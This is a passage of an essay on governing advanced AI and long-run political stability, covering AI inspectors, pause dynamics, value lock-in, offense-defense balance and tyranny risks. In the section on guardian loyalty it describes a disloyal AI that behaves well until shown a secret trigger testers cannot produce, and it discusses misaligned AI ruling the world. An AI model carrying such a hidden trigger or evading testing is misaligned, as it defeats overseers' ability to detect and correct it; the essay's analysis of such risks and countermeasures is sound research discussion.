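The system would also need regular upgrades to stay ahead of the AI the two countries were building, and whoever controlled the upgrades could change the bargain. For these reasons, AI enforcement is unlikely to arrive in time to prevent the earliest conflicts over superintelligence.

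AI inspectors are a more modest and more promising idea. Two countries could agree on a program that examined a data centre's records, reported only whether the training runs had stayed within the limit, and then erased everything else. No human inspector would see the other country's secrets, which could ease the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe. Both sides would still have to trust the program and the computer it ran on, but a mistake would do much less harm than one made by a machine with an army. An AI inspector could also keep up with AI research, which human inspectors can't. The governments would still have to decide how to respond to any violation it reported.

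### What slowing down could make worse

A common objection is that slowing down helps whoever is less careful. If capability doubles every month and only the leader adopts a 90-day wait, a rival that started three months behind catches up in four months. This gives competing companies a reason to keep going, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement among them that none can slow down alone. A national law would solve the problem among companies in the United States, but not between the United States and China.

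If the leader slows down, followers that mostly copy its published methods and train on its models' answers will slow down too, but followers that do most of the research themselves will overtake it. A single 90-day halt could use up the whole public American lead over China. A waiting period would use up less, because research with older models would continue. The United States could therefore adopt a short waiting period on its own, but to keep it in place through several generations of models, it would need either a similar rule in China or export controls tight enough to hold China back.

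Another worry is that a pause builds up unused computing power. At recent growth rates for chips and software, the first large training run after a one-year ban could be 9 to 12 times as powerful as the last one before it. After a 90-day ban, it would be less than twice as powerful. A large, sudden jump could be more dangerous than steady growth. To avoid such a jump, a long pause could also limit new chips or let companies return to full speed only in steps. The pause itself might slow growth in computing power, since investors would have less reason to pay for chips that nobody could use for training.

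The danger I would weigh most heavily for political order is concentrated power.

Someone who can block any training run can block those of competitors or critics, and may be tempted to exempt their own runs. A government that used evaluators to learn everything about the best models, while stopping others from building them, would have the exclusive access that makes a coup easier. Congress could reduce this risk by licensing several independent testers, letting companies appeal to a court, and making the powers expire unless renewed.

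Slowing down can also concentrate power in companies. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better protection against misuse. This keeps dangerous abilities from criminals, but for a time only the company's own staff can use its strongest models. A speed limit that restricted releases but not internal use would widen this gap between insiders and everyone else, so the limit would have to cover internal use as well.

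## Could the world settle down after the transition?

Limits on AI would have to work for as long as the danger lasts. If superintelligence brings one dangerous decade followed by a calm world, a temporary agreement might be enough. If every later century is as risky as the first, something will eventually go wrong no matter how good the agreement is.

Suppose a political order has a 0.1% chance of collapsing each year, a tenth of the yearly risk of great-power war in the earlier examples. Its chance of survival still halves about every 700 years. To last for much longer, it needs a far lower risk, or one that keeps falling:

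| Yearly risk of collapse | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1% | 37% | 1 in 22,000 | Almost zero |
| Starts at 0.1% and halves every century | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Always 1 in 10 million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 90% |

If the risk halves every century, nearly all the danger comes in the first few centuries, and an order that survives them is almost safe.

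*AGI and Lock-in* explains how AGI could bring the risk down that far. People could store a detailed set of values without loss and build institutions of AI systems to pursue those values. If most of the world's economic and military power backed such an institution, it could hold off challengers for millions of years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that this is feasible, but say much less about how likely it is.

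### How earlier orders ended

They name four things that have brought down governments in the past, and explain why each might stop.

Foreign intervention is the most obvious source of instability. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish invaders and their local allies conquered it. Outsiders can also change a country without invading. Japan had almost given up guns, but it rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Neither could happen under a world government, because there would be no outsiders. Nobody has formed one yet, but this is weak evidence about the future, since it has only recently become technically possible.

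Ageing and death force every regime to hand power to successors, who may want something else. AI systems don't age, and medicine might stop people from ageing too. But this may matter less than it seems, because an analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited by Finnveden and colleagues, found that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.

New technology can favour new values. Farming, for example, let large groups live close together, which favoured hierarchy over equality. This source of change would end at technological maturity, when a civilisation has invented everything that could cause a large shift in power. AI progress has to level off eventually, but nobody knows when the rest of technology would. Finnveden and colleagues argue that new inventions might stop shifting power even before technological maturity. If one coalition already controls nearly everything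 and can make as many loyal workers as it wants, a powerless group is unlikely to overtake it just because an invention suits that group's values.

A rebellion succeeds either because soldiers and police join it or stand aside, or because the rebels can defeat them. Loyal AI forces would neither join nor stand aside, and if they were far enough ahead of the rebels in power, the rebels couldn't defeat them.

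Only the end of ageing seems likely to happen without special effort. The other remedies mostly assume that someone already dominates the world and has AI systems that stay loyal, so the case for lasting order depends on those two assumptions.

### Keeping a goal unchanged

Writing preserves people's words better than their intentions. The Bible has survived for many centuries, but nobody can ask the people who wrote it what they think about cloning. With AGI, the founders of an institution could train an AI on their views, question it about thousands of difficult cases and save a copy. Officials could then run the copy and ask it about each new dispute. MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, about the American constitution.

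Storing the copy would be the easy part. Engineers can protect digital data by repeating it or by using more efficient error-correcting codes, and they can keep copies on several continents so that no single earthquake destroys them all.

Repetition also reduces errors in decisions. If five copies of an AI vote on a question and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority will be wrong about once in 100,000 votes. With seven copies, it will be wrong about once in three million.

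But copies of the same AI have the same blind spots. If one question in 1,000 misleads all of them in the same way, the majority will be wrong on at least one question in 1,000, however many copies vote. Finnveden and colleagues think it is fair to assume that errors are independent when they come from small hardware faults, but not when they come from anything larger.

One proposed way to catch mistakes shared by copies of the AI is to give them the same evidence in different orders. If the verdict depends on the order, something is wrong. A version of the AI that knew only what the founders knew could also review a summary of the better-informed version's plans, and object if they broke a rule that the less-informed version never wanted broken.

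These checks would catch some drift, but it isn't always clear what counts as drift. Suppose the founders wrote "one person, one vote", and centuries later people can copy their minds. An AI could arguably follow the rule either by giving every copy a vote or by refusing to. The institution could avoid the question by banning copying. It could also ban whole areas of philosophy, or stop technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident about a million years of stability on Earth because complete stagnation would be compatible with it. That makes their claim easier to defend but less relevant to a world that people would want. An institution that allows more change needs its AI systems to learn more, which gives them more chances to drift.

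### Would the guardians stay loyal?

Nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI reliably. Finnveden and colleagues think a lasting institution would need to solve only an easier version of the problem, because AI of roughly human ability would be enough. If the institution could ban rival systems, its own AI would not need to be the fastest or cheapest, so it could spend years examining each design. It could test copies in thousands of simulated crises and reset each copy to a tested state after every job. They add that such treatment might be seriously wrong if the AI systems had morally important experiences.

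A disloyal AI could still wait for a signal that its testers couldn't produce. For example, it might behave perfectly until somebody showed it the two enormous prime factors of a particular number. The AI could quickly check the factors by multiplying them, but working them out from the number is practically impossible, so testers who didn't have them couldn't set off the bad behaviour in a test. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising an AI closely whenever it meets something unprecedented, and reading its internal computations to find out what it intends.

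Those methods are not good enough yet, even for the far weaker models that METR reviewed at Anthropic. This is only weak evidence against a claim about what people could eventually do with enough time and money. It is more worrying for the transition, because people would have to solve the problem before misaligned systems became too powerful to stop. Finnveden and colleagues think failure would probably leave misaligned AI ruling the world, which might also be very stable.

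Upgrades add to the risk. If an institution replaced its AI systems every month, and each replacement had a 0.1% chance of being disloyal, there would be an 11% chance of at least one disloyal replacement within ten years. The institution could stop upgrading only if it could also stop everyone else from building better systems.

Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storing values and fending off challengers solid, but they are less certain of the one about loyalty. They still think an institution could probably eliminate nearly all internal drift if it wanted to. Their case is good for drift caused by random faults, but considerably weaker for drift caused by mistakes that all the guardians share.

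### Holding off every challenger

A dominant institution is a government or other body with uncontested military and economic superiority. Natural disasters would be a minor problem for it. Toby Ord has put the risk that they cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse at about 1 in 10,000 this century. At that rate, humanity would have a 37% chance of avoiding both for a million years. An institution run by machines could do better, because asteroids and volcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust and killing crops. Machines could run on nuclear power until the dust cleared.

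People would be harder to control than dust. The most extreme method would be to have an AI watch each person all the time. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year per person, several times the world's average income. Bostrom calculates in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that monitoring everyone at $140 a person would take less than 1% of the world's output. The price of computing would have to fall about 630-fold to reach that level. If it kept halving every two and a half years, that would take about 23 years, or less if an economic explosion made the world much richer.

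Such close surveillance might be unnecessary. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution might need to prevent only a few things, mainly weapons of mass destruction, the rise of a rival power and unauthorised departures into space. People could still vote and change the laws.

Their main doubt is about hacking, because a centralised world might have weaknesses that a divided one would lack. If every security robot ran the same software, a single flaw could disable all of them at once, and one misleading question could fool every copy of an AI judge. The institution could reduce this risk by running several different systems, but it would then have to prevent conflict between them.

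### Who would set it up?

Finnveden and colleagues expect agreement to be a much bigger obstacle than cost. The difficulties of jointly building an AI enforcer would apply here too, on a larger scale. But governments could start with an institution designed to last a few decades, then extend it as they learned to make AI more reliable and became more certain of what they wanted to protect.

The chance that somebody has set up a lasting order also grows over time, because it needs to happen only once. If each century brings a 5% chance of it, it becomes more likely than not within about 1,400 years. This assumes that the chance per century stays the same and that such an order would last.

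One country might also reach that position without anyone's agreement. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company with a temporary lead in technology could seize resources elsewhere in the solar system. It might gain up to a billion times the energy Earth receives from the sun, and so outgrow everyone else without a war. However, it would need many rockets and robots, which rivals would see.

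In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future could be, mostly through things other than extinction or an AI takeover.

### If several powers remain

In a multipolar world, several independent powers hold comparable strength. Five powers make ten pairs. If each pair had a 0.01% chance of going to war in a given year, the chance of a war somewhere would be about 0.1% a year, and the chance of continued peace would halve every 700 years. With 20 powers and 190 pairs, it would halve every 37 years. Many pairs of countries have nothing to fight about, so the real risk would grow more slowly than the number of pairs, but each year's risk would still have to keep falling over time for peace to last.

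Whether the world could settle down depends a lot on whether attack or defence is easier. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask how the balance between the two changes when both sides spend more, as they could after an economic explosion. In their model of an invasion, the attacker picks where to strike and the defender has to guard the whole border.

Take a border with ten crossing points. At most one unit of troops can usefully fight at each point, and an attacker loses two soldiers for every defender it has to overcome. The defender spreads its army evenly, while the attacker concentrates on as few points as possible:

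| Size of each army, in units | Force that breaks through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 or more | None |

When both armies are small, the defence has gaps, so growth in both armies helps the attacker at first. Once the defender can guard every point well, further growth helps the defender.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in hacking. Suppose a program has 100 unknown flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find some at random. The attacker can use only those the defender has missed. If each side finds 10, the attacker can expect 9 usable flaws. If each finds 50, it can expect 25, and if each finds 90, it can expect 9 again. Better AI could therefore make hacking worse for some years and then much rarer. The decline would come sooner if both sides' tools tended to find the same flaws, and later if programmers kept adding new ones.

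Missile defence probably doesn't follow this pattern. If both sides' arsenals grow together, a defence that stops 90% of missiles lets one through when 10 are fired, but 100 when 1,000 are fired. Defenders can't easily fill the sky with interceptors, because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

Between nuclear powers, this could help keep the peace by preserving deterrence. Better defence may therefore not always favour peace, and Garfinkel and Dafoe draw no firm conclusion about war. In the two-state model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, a strong advantage for defence is best, because deterrence takes few arms. A moderate advantage for attack is worst, because states arm heavily and their wars are large. When attack has a very strong advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller and quicker. If attack were very easy, improving defences could thus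 make the world worse before making it better.

Space might eventually make a multipolar order permanent. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a summary of MacAskill's argument, considers the possibility that star systems are much easier to defend than to attack. Whoever held each system after the first division of space could then keep it indefinitely, so stability would not require a single ruler. Because the first division would matter so much, the race to claim territory could be dangerous.

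### Weapons that anyone can make

Peace between governments would not protect the world from a weapon that one person could make at home. Bostrom imagines what would have happened if setting off a nuclear explosion had required only glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the method secret forever or removed all the ingredients, and a few people in any large population would have used it.

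Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half the world's economic output for over a decade. At present, states can't reliably stop every secret plot, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom calls this the "semi-anarchic default condition".

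Even an expensive weapon could be dangerous if it let whichever state struck first escape retaliation, because ordinary governments might use it out of fear that a rival would strike first. Millions of people might also each do a little harm for an ordinary benefit, as with a much worse form of global warming. Or an invention could cause a disaster that nobody foresaw.

Bostrom thinks more than one person in a million might be willing to cause mass destruction even if it killed them. In a world of eight billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. If each of them could destroy a city and the police stopped 99.9% of them, about eight cities would still be lost. If each could release a plague that killed everyone, the police would have to stop all 8,000.

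Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If it is true, a multipolar world could survive only if every country policed its people well enough, because one failure anywhere might be fatal. Better defences, such as quickly developed vaccines, could help against some weapons, but he sees no general solution without extremely effective policing and some form of global governance. He also doubts that governments could wait until they saw the danger, because such a system would take years to build and the warning might come only days ahead.

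### Would competition keep changing the world?

Robin Hanson doubts that AI would make anyone's values permanent. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias, he points out that nations, clubs and firms can live far longer than people, yet their values change. Software doesn't die either, but it "consistently rots". He also thinks a single power could take over the world only if one AI improved extraordinarily fast, which he considers unlikely.

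The comparison with software is only partly convincing. An old program usually stops working because the machines and programs around it have changed, while a saved copy stays the same. An institution could restart its AI judges from a saved copy, whereas a nation can't bring back its founders. Still, the judges would have to apply old goals to a changed world, and Hanson doubts that an AI's values would stay separate from everything else it learned. Governments could also create a dominant institution gradually and by agreement rather than through a takeover, though they may never agree.

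Holden Karnofsky, an earlier writer on lock-in cited in *AGI and Lock-in*, thinks technology could remove most sources of change, including death and natural disasters. He is less sure it could remove competition between societies, because advanced societies could still attack and threaten one another. He considers lock-in a serious possibility but is far from confident in the argument for it.

Competition might lead to a predictable result. Suppose one society reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year, while another spends some of its income on art and leisure and grows by 9%. If they start out equal, the first is about 2.5 times as large as the second after a century and about six times as large after two. The most ambitious and hard-working societies could eventually own nearly everything, even if nobody wanted that.

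With AI, a society that loved art could tell its machines to grow as fast as possible now and leave the art for later. Competition would then mainly disadvantage impatient societies, and patient ones could keep very different values. They would still need enough military strength to protect what they had saved.

Hanson thinks that competition may eventually make values converge, but that this would happen much faster if central powers regulated it. MacAskill wants a long period in which people are safe from catastrophe and can debate how to live before they make irreversible choices. Hanson replies that any authority strong enough to protect such a debate could also end it.

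### A tyranny with no way out

All four sources of instability have also freed people from bad governments. Foreign armies ended Nazi rule. Within weeks of Stalin's death in 1953, his successors ordered the release of about a million prisoners. Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in other countries were visibly richer and happier. Portuguese soldiers overthrew their country's dictatorship in 1974. An institution that made all four impossible would protect terrible governments just as well as good ones.

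*Persistent Path-Dependence* describes a hypothetical Stalin who could copy his own mind to fill the Politburo, the police and the army. A future dictator might not need surveillance if most citizens were AI systems designed to support the regime. Bostrom adds that a bad world government might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way to live.

A tyranny with a 2% chance of ending each year lasts 50 years on average. If AI reduced that chance to 0.001%, the average would rise to 100,000 years.

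Suppose a dominant institution would remove a 0.1% yearly risk of collapse, but there was a 5% chance that a tyrant would take control of it while it was being set up. Over 50 years, the chance of collapse without the institution would be about 5%, so the two risks would be about equal. Over 1,000 years, the chance of collapse would be about 63%, and the institution would seem well worth the risk of tyranny.

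In that comparison, collapse is as permanent as the tyranny, but most collapses are temporary. Germany and Japan recovered within a few decades of the Second World War. The case for permanent protection is therefore strongest against disasters nobody could recover from, such as an engineered plague that killed everyone. It is much weaker against revolutions, recessions or the fall of a particular government, which people can survive and sometimes need.

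A permanent ban on such weapons could leave most other questions open, though inspectors who could enforce it everywhere would have tools that a tyrant would want. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, MacAskill argued against fixing today's best guesses about the ideal future, because they probably contain errors that nobody can see yet. He also thought it safer for a coalition of democracies to build superintelligence than for any single country or company. A coalition's members could check one another only if each kept enough independent power to refuse an order, which would mean giving up some stability.
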